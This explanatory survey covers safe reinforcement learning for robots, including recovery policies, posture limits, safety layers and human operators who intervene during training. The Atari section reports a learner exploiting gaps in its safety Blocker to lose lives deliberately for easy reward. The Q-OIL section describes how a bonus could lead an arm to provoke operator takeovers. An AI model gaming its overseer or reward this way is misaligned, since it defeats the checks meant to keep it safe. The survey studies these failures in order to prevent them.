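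The ratio is a poor guide for someone who owns an expensive robot, because the same score can come from very different numbers of collisions. A score of 10 could mean 99 successes with 9 collisions, or 9 successes with none. The paper also plots successes and collisions separately, and these plots show that the method was generally safer and more successful than the alternatives on the surgical robot.

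The researchers also checked which component caused the remaining violations. In the simulated block task without a moving obstacle, 95% to 98% happened after the recovery policy had taken over. The critic had detected the danger, but too late or in a position from which the recovery policy couldn't escape. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. Results from the block task alone would therefore have been misleading about which component to improve on the surgical robot.

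Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could trigger a call to a human supervisor instead. This might have helped in the block task, but it wouldn't have prevented the surgical robot's collisions, because the critic would never have triggered the call.

### Posture limits for a walking robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the safety critic with what people already know about four-legged robots. Two of the researchers had worked on the Minitaur. Their hardware experiments used the Unitree A1, the robot that later learned to walk in 20 minutes.

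Here the learner adjusts the gait instead of controlling the joints directly. It chooses settings such as how often each leg steps, how long a foot stays in the air and where it lands. A conventional controller turns these settings into motor torques by *model predictive control*, which plans a short way ahead with a physics model and replans continually. The robot can therefore more or less walk before the learner has had any training, unlike the A1 in *A Walk in the Park*.

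The *trigger set* contains the states in which the recovery policy takes over. For the A1 these are all states with at least one of the following:

- a torso height below 20 cm or above 30 cm
- a roll or pitch of more than 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees
- a sideways speed above 0.5 m per second
- a roll speed above 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second

The robot has fallen if its torso is less than 10 cm high, and the recovery policy should take over while it can still prevent this. The researchers first set the takeover limits using a theory of which disturbances a robot can recover from, then adjusted them by running a random policy on the real A1 until the takeovers prevented falls. Their published fall counts cover the training after this tuning.

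The limits apply only to the robot's current state, so an action that would take the robot over a limit still goes ahead, and the recovery policy has to deal with the result. Recovery RL can replace such an action before the motors carry it out, if its critic predicts the risk.

### Giving control back

The simplest rule is to return control to the learner as soon as the robot is back inside its limits, but this can make control switch rapidly back and forth, because the robot may be only just inside them and about to leave them again. The learner then gets no useful practice.

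Yang and colleagues add a second test for handing back control:

1. While the recovery policy is in control, the system predicts what would happen if the learner took over now. It uses a simplified physics model that treats the robot as a single body with forces acting at the feet.
2. If none of the next w predicted states is in the trigger set, the learner gets control back.
3. Otherwise the recovery policy acts for another step, and the test repeats.

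Each step lasts 0.016 seconds. In simulation, the researchers varied w in a "catwalk" task, where the robot has to walk with its left and right feet close together:

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps (0.08 s) | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps (0.16 s) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 steps (0.24 s) | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
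| 20 steps (0.32 s) | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking a third of a second ahead cut falls by more than 60% and reduced the reward by about 5%. Tightening the posture limits was a worse trade-off. With a ten-step look-ahead, halving the permitted sideways speed and roll speed reduced falls only from 335 to 275, while the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

A learner that is always rescued might come to depend on being rescued, so the system subtracts 1 point from the reward for every step the recovery policy takes. As in Recovery RL, it records the action the learner itself proposed. If a wide leg swing leads to a 50-step takeover, the learner loses 50 points over those steps, and training shifts it towards gaits that stay within the limits. Recovery RL has no such penalty, so its task policy learns to avoid takeovers only because they delay the task.

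### Fewer than five falls on the A1

The A1 trained on three tasks. Besides the catwalk, it learned to walk with less energy and to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, which it did by making small jumps.

| Task | Training data | Falls | Result | Steps under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot | from 20% to almost 0% |
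| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal | 6.8% at first |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | fewer than 5 | up to four jumps instead of two | from 82.5% to 67.5% |

The abstract reports a total of fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time. The three tasks add up to 102 minutes, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the other 13. Some of that time may have gone to repositioning the robot and changing batteries, which they left out of the 45 minutes.

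This result is much better than the HoneyBadger's best run, which had 15 falls in 25 minutes, but the A1 had a working controller underneath the learner, while the HoneyBadger had to learn to move its joints. In the two-leg task, the recovery policy also did most of the moving, even at the end.

In simulation, where the researchers used a heavier robot and added a fourth task, pacing, their method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods they compared it with. The robot fell in 2.46% of its attempts at the catwalk, 7.19% at two-leg balance and 9.50% at pacing. The researchers partly attribute pacing's high rate to the takeovers, because the recovery policy uses a different gait and the sudden change makes the robot wobble.

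The hardware tests didn't use the look-ahead because it needed too much computation. Instead, the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it took over. The low number of falls is therefore evidence for the posture limits and the recovery controller, but it doesn't show whether the handback test works.

The efficient-gait and catwalk learners started from scratch on the robot, but the two-leg learner trained in simulation first because it needed more data. The recovery policy for all three tasks also came from simulation. Yang and colleagues had trained a neural network as the recovery policy, but a model predictive controller tuned in simulation worked better on the real A1. They suspect this was because the controller had fewer parameters to tune, which left less room to exploit the simulator's errors.

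The paper also includes a theorem that bounds how much worse the system, with its imperfect physics model, can follow a target path than an ideal planner that knows exactly how the robot moves. The bound is zero if the model is perfect, and otherwise grows with the model's error and the number of steps. The theorem isn't a safety guarantee, because it doesn't limit the number of falls. It also assumes linear dynamics, meaning that the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the action. A walking robot's dynamics aren't linear, although Yang and colleagues argue that the assumption is roughly true over a very short time step.

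### Where a critic misjudges, and where nothing else will do

Yang and colleagues object that a safety critic of this kind learns from the wrong behaviour, because its training data come from a policy that tries to cause violations. If almost every visit to a posture in the data ended in a crash, the critic will rate that posture as dangerous, even for a learner that would have kept walking without trouble.

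On the A1's catwalk task, the robot didn't fall during the first round of training with Recovery RL, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% under the paper's own method. The critic kept the robot safe but was of little use, because the learner controlled only about a quarter of the steps. In the simulated catwalk, the critic was overcautious and still let the robot fall more often.

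The objection is fair for the version they tested, whose critic learned in simulation from a policy that maximised violations. It applies less clearly to the original, because Thananjeyan and colleagues collected collision data on the surgical robot itself, and their critic keeps learning from the actual mixture of task and recovery actions. However, correcting the critic this way takes time, and a learner that controls only a quarter of the steps produces new evidence slowly.

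A critic is more useful when nobody can write down the limits. It's easy to specify a torso height of 20 cm, but hard to define all the camera images in which a stack of blocks is about to topple. Recovery RL needs only examples labelled as violations, not an equation for how blocks fall or a list of dangerous positions. An approximate physics model may not exist for a milk carton in a crowded fridge, but one usually exists for a quadruped, and the A1 results suggest that it's worth using.

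### Failures a person has to clear up

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both designs. Its safety critic is a learned world model, which predicts the next few steps as Yang's physics model does but requires no equations. The paper addresses failures that need human help, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

Before practice starts, people demonstrate three things: how to do the task, how to get out of a dangerous situation, and how to fail. The system trains the task policy, the recovery policy and the world model on these demonstrations. During practice only the task policy changes. Before each action, the world model predicts what the task policy would do over the next H steps and adds up the predicted failures:

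C_H = Σ γ_riskⁱ⁻ᵗ · C(zᵢ, aᵢ), for i from t to t + H

Here zᵢ is the model's encoding of the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action the task policy would take there, and C is the predicted failure cost. The recovery policy takes over if the sum is above a threshold.

This partly answers the objection about worst-case data. The world model learns from failures, but it predicts what will happen using the current task policy's actions. If the learner has become more careful, its predicted path changes at once, without retraining the critic. Like other learned world models, this one still cannot reliably predict failures that are missing from its training data.

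Li and colleagues tested the idea on FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks they adapted for the purpose. To isolate the effect of the world model, they replaced it with a critic like the one in Recovery RL and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table gives the average number of failed attempts in a million steps:

| Task | What counts as a failure | World model | Recovery RL's critic |
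|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 |
| Bounded Soccer | ball leaves the workspace | 879 | 1,687 |
| Fragile Push Wall | object hits a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Obstructed Push | robot or object hits a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where small early errors have large effects later. In the vase task, results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The complete system reduced failures by 43.6% on average compared with a learner that had no protection.

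In the physical tests, a Franka arm had to push a supposedly fragile object past a wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower around in its way, and kick a ball across uneven artificial turf. In 50 practice attempts per task, the system had 73.1% fewer failures on average than the unprotected learner. Each step in a failure state counts as a failure, so one long contact with the wall can count many times.

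People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the arm through demonstrations, including deliberate failures. With only 50 training attempts to protect, staging failures beforehand could cancel out much of the benefit of avoiding them later. The preparation makes more sense when training is longer or when people can stage the failures with unbreakable objects.

Li and colleagues also report an average performance improvement of 11.3%, which, according to their table, is the gain over the system's own starting score. The unprotected learner gained about 15% by the same measure, though it started lower and finished lower on two of the three tasks. Protection therefore didn't make the arm learn faster, but it did no obvious harm to the final result.

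### Learning from actions the learner didn't choose

During a takeover, Failure-Aware RL stores the recovery policy's action and trains the task policy on it. The task policy learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy method that assumes the data came from the policy being trained. *SafeExplorer* analyses what goes wrong when some of the data comes from a recovery policy.

Suppose the learner would lean back 5% of the time in a certain posture, while the recovery policy always does. The training data then contain this movement 20 times as often as the learner would produce it. PPO makes actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out, and it weighs each one as if the learner had chosen it. The update therefore moves the learner in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. *SafeExplorer* accepts that the relabelling in Recovery RL is consistent for an off-policy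 method such as SAC.

The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each action's influence by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the recovery policy's probability of choosing it. In the example, this ratio is 0.05 / 1, which cancels the factor of 20. But real motor commands are continuous, so the ratio has to use probability densities. A learner that adds randomness to its commands has a density, but a recovery policy that always gives the same command in the same state does not, so the ratio is undefined. Many recovery policies, including model predictive controllers, are deterministic in this way.

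*SafeExplorer* leaves the recovery steps out of the update instead. The direction in which to change the learner is

∇J = E[ ( Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) · r(τ) ], summed only over steps in the safe region

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make action aₜ more likely, and r(τ) is the total discounted reward of the attempt. The total still includes what happened during takeovers. If a wide step takes the robot out of the safe region and the recovery policy fails to catch it, the penalty for the fall counts against the wide step. The recovery policy's own movements don't enter the sum, because changing the learner would not have changed them. The paper proves that this gives the correct direction on average for the learner and recovery policy working together.

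Because the learner now gets no instruction on what to do outside the safe region, a separate part of the method trains it to copy the recovery policy's actions there, using only takeovers that succeeded. Meanwhile, the safe region grows, so the learner gradually has to handle more situations by itself.

The experiments compared total falls in simulation, averaged over ten runs. They included adaptations of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method that use PPO and the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer:

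| Simulated robot | PPO, no recovery | Adapted Recovery RL | Adapted Yang and colleagues | *SafeExplorer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (runs in a plane) | 3,899 | 1,298 | 1,135 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 | 55,202 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 | 5,410 | 830 |

On the Ant, both adaptations fell more often than a learner with no recovery policy. The Ant's recovery policy was weak, and 8.7% of its takeovers ended in a fall even under SafeExplorer. A learner that depends on such a policy keeps returning to dangerous states and never learns to avoid them. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions that didn't restrict copying to successful takeovers reached it in at most two. On a different simulated robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. The paper recommends measuring how often a recovery policy prevents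 a fall before relying on it.

SafeExplorer's recovery policy was trained in simulation, and that training itself involved falls. The method reduces falls by factors of 255 on the HalfCheetah, 43 on the Ant and 21 on the Go1 if the falls from training the recovery policy are left out, and by factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 if they are included. The smaller factors are the relevant ones for a robot that has to learn its recovery policy on its own hardware and uses it for only one task.

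The Go1's 830 falls would also be far too many for a physical robot. They occurred over 16 million steps, a rate of about 0.05 per thousand, much lower than the HoneyBadger's 0.75. But 16 million steps is 800 times as much training as the real A1 needed in *A Walk in the Park*. The paper suggests that the method could also fine-tune a policy already trained in simulation.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

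A *safety layer* leaves the learner in control and changes each command only as much as safety requires. Many use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The layer solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose the action a closest to a_task, subject to ḣ ≥ −α · h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. For an arm moving towards a wall, h could be its distance from the wall and α could be 2 per second. Far from the wall, the layer doesn't change the learner's commands. At 10 cm, the arm may approach at up to 20 cm per second, so if the learner commands 30, the layer reduces it to 20. At 1 cm, the limit is 2 cm per second. If the arm always stays within these limits, it never hits the wall.

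*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tests such a layer on a full-sized humanoid, the Unitree H1. The layer enforces limits on joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions. A policy that had already been trained with safety constraints still broke the limits 10.04 times per second on the real robot, and the layer reduced this to 0.80. That is still 48 violations a minute, though most violations of this kind are much less serious than a fall. On a Kinova arm, the layer eliminated violations. Both robots were running finished policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well a layer protects a robot that is still learning.

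A policy trained without a safety layer has not adapted to it, so combining the two can produce clumsy or overcautious behavior. *CBF-RL* (2025) therefore uses a barrier function during training, both to correct actions and to adjust the reward. A Unitree G1 humanoid running the resulting policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a safety layer correcting its actions. Yang and colleagues' penalty for takeovers similarly teaches the learner to need less help.

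A barrier function requires a formula for the safety boundary and a model of how each command affects it, so it can't be used for the milk carton either. It also has to account for the robot's limits, because an arm that can't brake fast enough will hit the wall even if the layer commands the right speed.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of checking for danger on simulated robots. One uses a learned estimate of whether the current state is safe, and it greatly reduced violations during training but didn't eliminate them. The other predicts whether a fallback policy could still bring the robot to a known safe state. A simulated car trained with this check had no violations, because a stopped car is safe. Stopping wouldn't work as a recovery policy for a two-legged robot that has to keep adjusting its balance.

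## Human operators who intervene during training

A recovery policy can take over only if a critic or a hand-written rule detects the danger. A person can see that a milk carton is about to tip without either, so in several robot-arm systems an operator watches the training and takes control when necessary. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doubted that a person could keep up with the learner. A year later, researchers at Oxford and Stanford tested human intervention in video games and estimated how much of a person's time it would take.

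### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check each action the learner proposed in a video game, along with the current screen, before the game received it. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the learner got a penalty instead of its normal reward. The person did this for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

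The software recorded every decision the person made, and the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold low because they preferred blocking a harmless action to letting a catastrophic one through. The Blocker then replaced the person and oversaw the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose some events to forbid. In Pong the learner had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Changing the learner's action at the last moment could prevent any forbidden event, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

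Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight eliminated them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder because a learner that lost a life at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where points were easy to earn. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because its training data contained few similar frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learner will find a Blocker's gaps by trial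 and error if exploiting them earns a reward, and the same could happen with a safety critic on a robot.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could win, yet the learner never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, it rarely practised doing so, and further training overwrote what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers froze the network, the attempts almost disappeared. A learner may therefore still need protection after an hour of safe behaviour.

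### What it costs to watch

The person's working time depends on how many catastrophes the Blocker needs to see and how long they take to turn up:

C = t · ρ · N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes in the training data, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, so C was about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

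Pong took little human time because the new learner constantly moved towards the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a learner, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or roughly 110 days, to teach the Blocker one simple rule. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms.

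So the safer the learner, the longer it takes to train its Blocker. One remedy they suggest is to seek out catastrophes early, as Thananjeyan and colleagues later did by deliberately steering their surgical robot into obstacles. Another is to use a learner that needs less experience, although this can backfire by making catastrophes rarer in the data.

### An operator beside the robot arm

Robot learning has since become efficient enough for a person to watch an entire run. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that trains one or two robot arms from camera images. It learned to push a memory module into a computer's motherboard in 32,000 steps. A person who took 0.8 seconds to judge each step could judge all of them in about seven hours.

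HIL-SERL's operator doesn't approve actions in advance, however. The robot acts ten times a second, and the operator reacts to what it does. Training a new task goes like this:

1. The operator steers the robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper when a hand pushes or twists it, and labels about 200 camera images as successes and 1,000 as failures. This takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for everything else.
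2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse whenever it seems useful, for a moment or for many steps, then lets go again.

Luo and colleagues recommend that the operator take over when the robot reaches a state it can't leave, or when it is stuck in a behavior that it would take a long time to unlearn by itself.

### How a correction trains the policy

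The system keeps two stores of experience. One starts with the demonstrations and adds the operator's corrections as training proceeds. The other collects everything that happens in practice, including both the robot's own steps and the corrections. Each training batch takes half its samples from each store.

Training uses corrections more often than the robot's own steps because corrections are in both the practice store and the demonstration store, and each batch draws equally from the two. Suppose the practice store holds 30,000 steps, including 1,000 corrections, and the demonstration store holds 2,000 demonstrated steps and the same 1,000 corrections. In a batch of 256, each of the robot's own steps has a 128/30,000 chance of being drawn, or about 0.4%. A correction has the same chance plus another 128/3,000, or about 4.7% in total, so training uses it about 11 times as often.

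The policy can improve on the operator's corrections instead of copying them. Because the algorithm is off-policy, the critic can learn from the operator's movements as easily as from the robot's, and the policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest. If the operator frees a jammed cable clumsily, the robot can use that method for a while and later find a quicker one, whereas a policy that learns by imitation would keep the clumsy method.

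Recovery RL stored the action the learner had proposed, so that the learner would learn that this action did not advance the task. HIL-SERL stores the action the operator carried out. Its data include no penalty or other mark to show that the learner needed rescuing, which can lead the critic to overrate bad states. Suppose the robot grasps a cable badly, and the operator takes over and plugs it in 20 steps later. With the discount of 0.98 that Luo and colleagues used for this task, a success 20 steps away is worth 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The critic should estimate what the current policy would achieve from the bad grasp, which may be nothing, but the only recorded attempt from that situation ended in success. The critic will therefore probably overestimate the value of the bad grasp.

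Luo and colleagues did see this kind of overestimation. They advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, particularly early in training. Operators got better results by making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

### Two hours of practice per task

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task in the table. The last column shows the success rate of a policy trained to imitate people.

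| Task | Training time | Robot steps | Who resets | Success by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 h | 32,000 | script | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 21,000 | script | 79% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 50,000 | script | 26% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 28,000 | person | 95% |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf (two arms) | 1 h | 18,000 | script | 35% |
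| Mount a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 36,000 | person | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 43,000 | person | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt on pulleys (two arms) | 6 h | 108,000 | person | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 10,000 | person | 8% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 25,000 | script | 46% |

The robot trained with HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. The comparison is reasonably fair because, for most tasks, the imitation policy had as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, and differed only in copying the corrections. Corrections are hard to give in the whip and pan tasks, so the imitation policy had demonstrations instead, 50 for the whip and 200 for the pan.

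Luo and colleagues also ran three tasks with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. The robot learned to flip the object in every trial, inserted the memory module in 48% of trials, and never mounted the dashboard panel. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed at all three tasks. These success rates come from a limited amount of practice, so they show how much an operator speeds up learning but don't measure whether the operator keeps the robot from harm.

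The *intervention rate* is the share of steps the operator controls. It started high and fell to zero by the end of training, and the takeovers got shorter. The imitation policy continued to need help, and its intervention rate did not decline steadily.

A person may still be needed after the intervention rate falls. In half of the tasks in the table, someone had to reset the scene after every attempt. The timing belt task took 108,000 steps in attempts of at most 200 steps, so it needed at least 540 manual resets. The four-fingered hand from 2021 took 25 hours to learn to insert a pipe, but it practised without human intervention. HIL-SERL reduces the time on the robot but requires an operator's full attention. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for the motherboard tasks, and certainly worthwhile if the arm wears out with use.

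### Protections that work without the operator

An operator can't prevent a robot from pressing too hard on a memory module, because the damage would be done before anyone noticed. HIL-SERL relies on the motor controller to limit the force. This controller carries out the policy's commands and runs 1,000 times a second.

The controller behaves like a spring and a damper between the gripper and a target position chosen by the policy. The further away the target, the harder the spring pulls. If a half-trained policy sets a target 10 cm inside the motherboard, the gripper can't get there, so the force just builds up. A softer spring would reduce the force but make the robot less accurate. Luo and colleagues instead limit the distance e between gripper and target to a maximum Δ, which caps the force at

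k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f

where k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d the strength of the damper and f the controller's frequency. Take an invented stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. A target 10 cm away would make the spring push with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg sack. With Δ at 1 cm, it pushes with at most 20. The policy can still ask for the inside of the motherboard as often as it likes.

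Other teams also limit where the arm may go. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up modelled on HIL-SERL and clips every command to a safety box around the workspace. It also removes the gripper's rotation, mainly to make the robot easier to steer.

The force limit doesn't apply to the whip and pan tasks, because the policy sets forces directly and there is no distance to a target position to limit. The Jenga task also had no live corrections from an operator.

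Luo and colleagues say that training didn't damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer started up. This is encouraging, but they measured success, speed and intervention rate, and didn't compare damage with and without an operator. The controller may well be the main reason the parts weren't damaged.

### Mostly a teacher

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), an early description of the method, a person overrides the agent to prevent unsafe behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. In practice, operators seem to spend much of their effort on something other than preventing such behaviour.

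Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people familiar with steering robots remotely as they supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The participants watched two camera views on a screen and used a SpaceMouse to take over. They controlled the arm for roughly a fifth of the study's about 200,000 steps. Because the arm was simulated, the researchers could also train a near-perfect policy for each task and use its critic to judge what the participants did.

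People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled for a while or reversed. The robot's actions just before a takeover looked almost the same as its other actions, which suggests that people were not stepping in at each bad action.

The corrections themselves were often poor. The researchers measured each action by how long the task would take after it, relative to the best possible action:

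suboptimality = (steps to the goal after this action) / (steps to the goal after the best action)

The best policy scores 1 by definition. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, so where the best action would have led to success in 20 steps, an average correction led to it in about 63. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The human action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. People are probably worse at correcting than at demonstrating because they have to start from whatever bad position the robot has reached.

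The study has some weaknesses as evidence about safety. Its protocol had participants take over when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so it isn't surprising that many takeovers followed a stall. It also used a simulator, where nothing can break and nobody can get hurt. Somebody standing next to an expensive arm might well react to speed or force instead. Progress also explains only part of the behaviour. The best model tested, which was based on progress, predicted 61% of the takeovers in data it hadn't seen, but when it predicted a takeover, it was right only 17.5% of the time.

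Even so, stalling fits what HIL-SERL's operators were asked to do, and people can react to a stall because it lasts long enough to notice. In research on robot arms, intervention is mainly used to teach the robot. It sometimes prevents an accident, but no one has measured how often.

### Should a takeover count for or against the learner?

An obvious way to use safety interventions in training is to penalize the learner for needing them. Saunders and colleagues did this in the Atari games, and Yang and colleagues subtracted a point of reward for every step their recovery policy took. RLIF does the same with human operators, assigning a negative reward at the moment the operator takes over. The operator's corrections don't need to be good, because RLIF learns mostly from when the operator stepped in.

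Q-OIL does the opposite and gives a bonus for the operator's steps, so that the robot explores where the operator took it. This is risky because the bonus also raises the value of the step before the takeover. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 0.97, the value of the mistake that prompted the takeover would rise by 0.097. An arm could then learn to jam a peg so that the operator takes over.

Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics, whose targets are

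task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where b is the bonus on a step taken by the operator and 0 on any other. Both look ahead using the task critic, which never contains a bonus, so the bonus stays on the correction itself. The policy follows the optimistic critic, along with a mild pull towards copying the corrections. As the operator steps in less often, the bonus matters less and less. In simulation, the version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew, whereas the version with two worked over a fiftyfold range.

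On a real Franka arm, with one person supervising, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. In a separate test in which four people supervised simulated robots, both RLIF and HIL-SERL's method failed to learn. But training was limited to 8,000 and 12,000 steps, and most of HIL-SERL's own tasks took at least 18,000, so the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would do with more time.

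None of these experiments included a count of accidents, so it is still unclear whether a bonus or a penalty is safer. A bonus draws the robot towards places where an operator had to take over, which makes more sense near a tricky peg hole than near the edge of a table. A penalty discourages the robot from going to such places, but they include the last difficult centimetre of an insertion, where operators often intervene.

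### Correcting a policy that already works

A robot that starts with a competent policy should need fewer rescues. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot and a pretrained vision-language-action model. They adjusted the model with 25 demonstrations per task and then froze it. As in the FIND system, a smaller second policy learned corrections to its movements:

action = (action of the frozen model) + η · (learned correction)

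The factor η limits the size of the corrections, so the robot explores around sensible movements instead of starting with random ones, much as the A1 explored around a crouch. The operator held a pair of leader arms that moved with the robot's arms, and could use them to steer the robot at any time.

One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, which requires stretching the pocket with one arm. After training, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with Q-OIL and in none with the same system without the bonus. The other task was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, and the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 without the bonus. With Q-OIL, the operator controlled 18% of the training steps in the bottle task and 11% in the pouring task, compared with 25% and 24% without the bonus.

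So a pretrained model doesn't remove the need for an operator, at least for tasks at the edge of its abilities. Both versions improved a lot on the easy first part of each task, picking up the bottle or the tube. Nearly all the difference between them was in the difficult second half.

### Automating the operator

If operators mostly respond to stalls, software might be able to do it for them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that the main cost of human-supervised training is slow, unproductive exploration and not catastrophic failure. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale V from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from the recent changes in V:

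R = (1 − V) · Σ γ_rⁱ · (ε − ΔVᵢ), for the last K steps

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago, ε is the progress expected per step and γ_r makes older steps count for less. Suppose the system looks back three steps, expects 0.02 per step and uses γ_r = 0.9. A robot stuck at V = 0.3 has R = 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × 0.02 ≈ 0.038. If V had been rising by 0.05 per step, R would be about −0.057. The system takes over when R, which a neural network predicts from the camera images, is high enough.

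It then searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation, picks a good state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards that state with a policy trained on those earlier recoveries. A brief dip in V, such as when the robot lets go to get a better grip, doesn't trigger a takeover.

On five tasks with a real arm, this reduced the share of steps under human control by 57%, from HIL-SERL's 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, which Deng and colleagues report as a relative increase of 8.6%. Each figure comes from 100 test attempts, so the gain could easily be chance, but the drop in human effort is much larger. The measure of human effort leaves out the work that went into the earlier takeovers.

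Deng and colleagues also tested Failure-Aware RL, which uses a world model and demonstrated failures. It needed human control for 24.6% of the steps and succeeded in 77% of the trials. They explain that a trigger based on failures doesn't detect a memory module that is very slightly out of place. But Failure-Aware RL is meant to prevent accidents, which the comparison doesn't count.

R is the wrong measure for safety because it falls as the robot makes better progress, even if the motion is dangerous. If an arm sweeps quickly towards its goal with somebody's hand in the way, R stays low until the moment of contact. Deng and colleagues accept that people are still important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

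### Less than one per cent

The same laboratory's next system, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), decides both when to take over and what kind of help to give. It can leave the learner in control, steer the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a short program built from ready-made movements such as "move", "grip" and "hold". During training, a scheduler learns which option works best in each situation, and it loses a little reward each time it chooses to help.

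A scheduler like this can use the program too much. If the program works from the first day, the learner never gets to act, and its improvement goes undetected. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve stretches of training in which the learner has to act alone. These stretches get longer if the learner keeps up with the demonstration and stays close to its path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays or a person has to step in for safety.

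| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (recovery based on one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene only equals HIL-SERL's success rate here, so its earlier lead may have been luck. HIL-SERL's operator was in control for 54% of the steps, compared with 34% in the earlier paper. Some of the tasks were different, but the gap also suggests that the intervention rate depends a good deal on the operator, and that rates from different laboratories aren't comparable.

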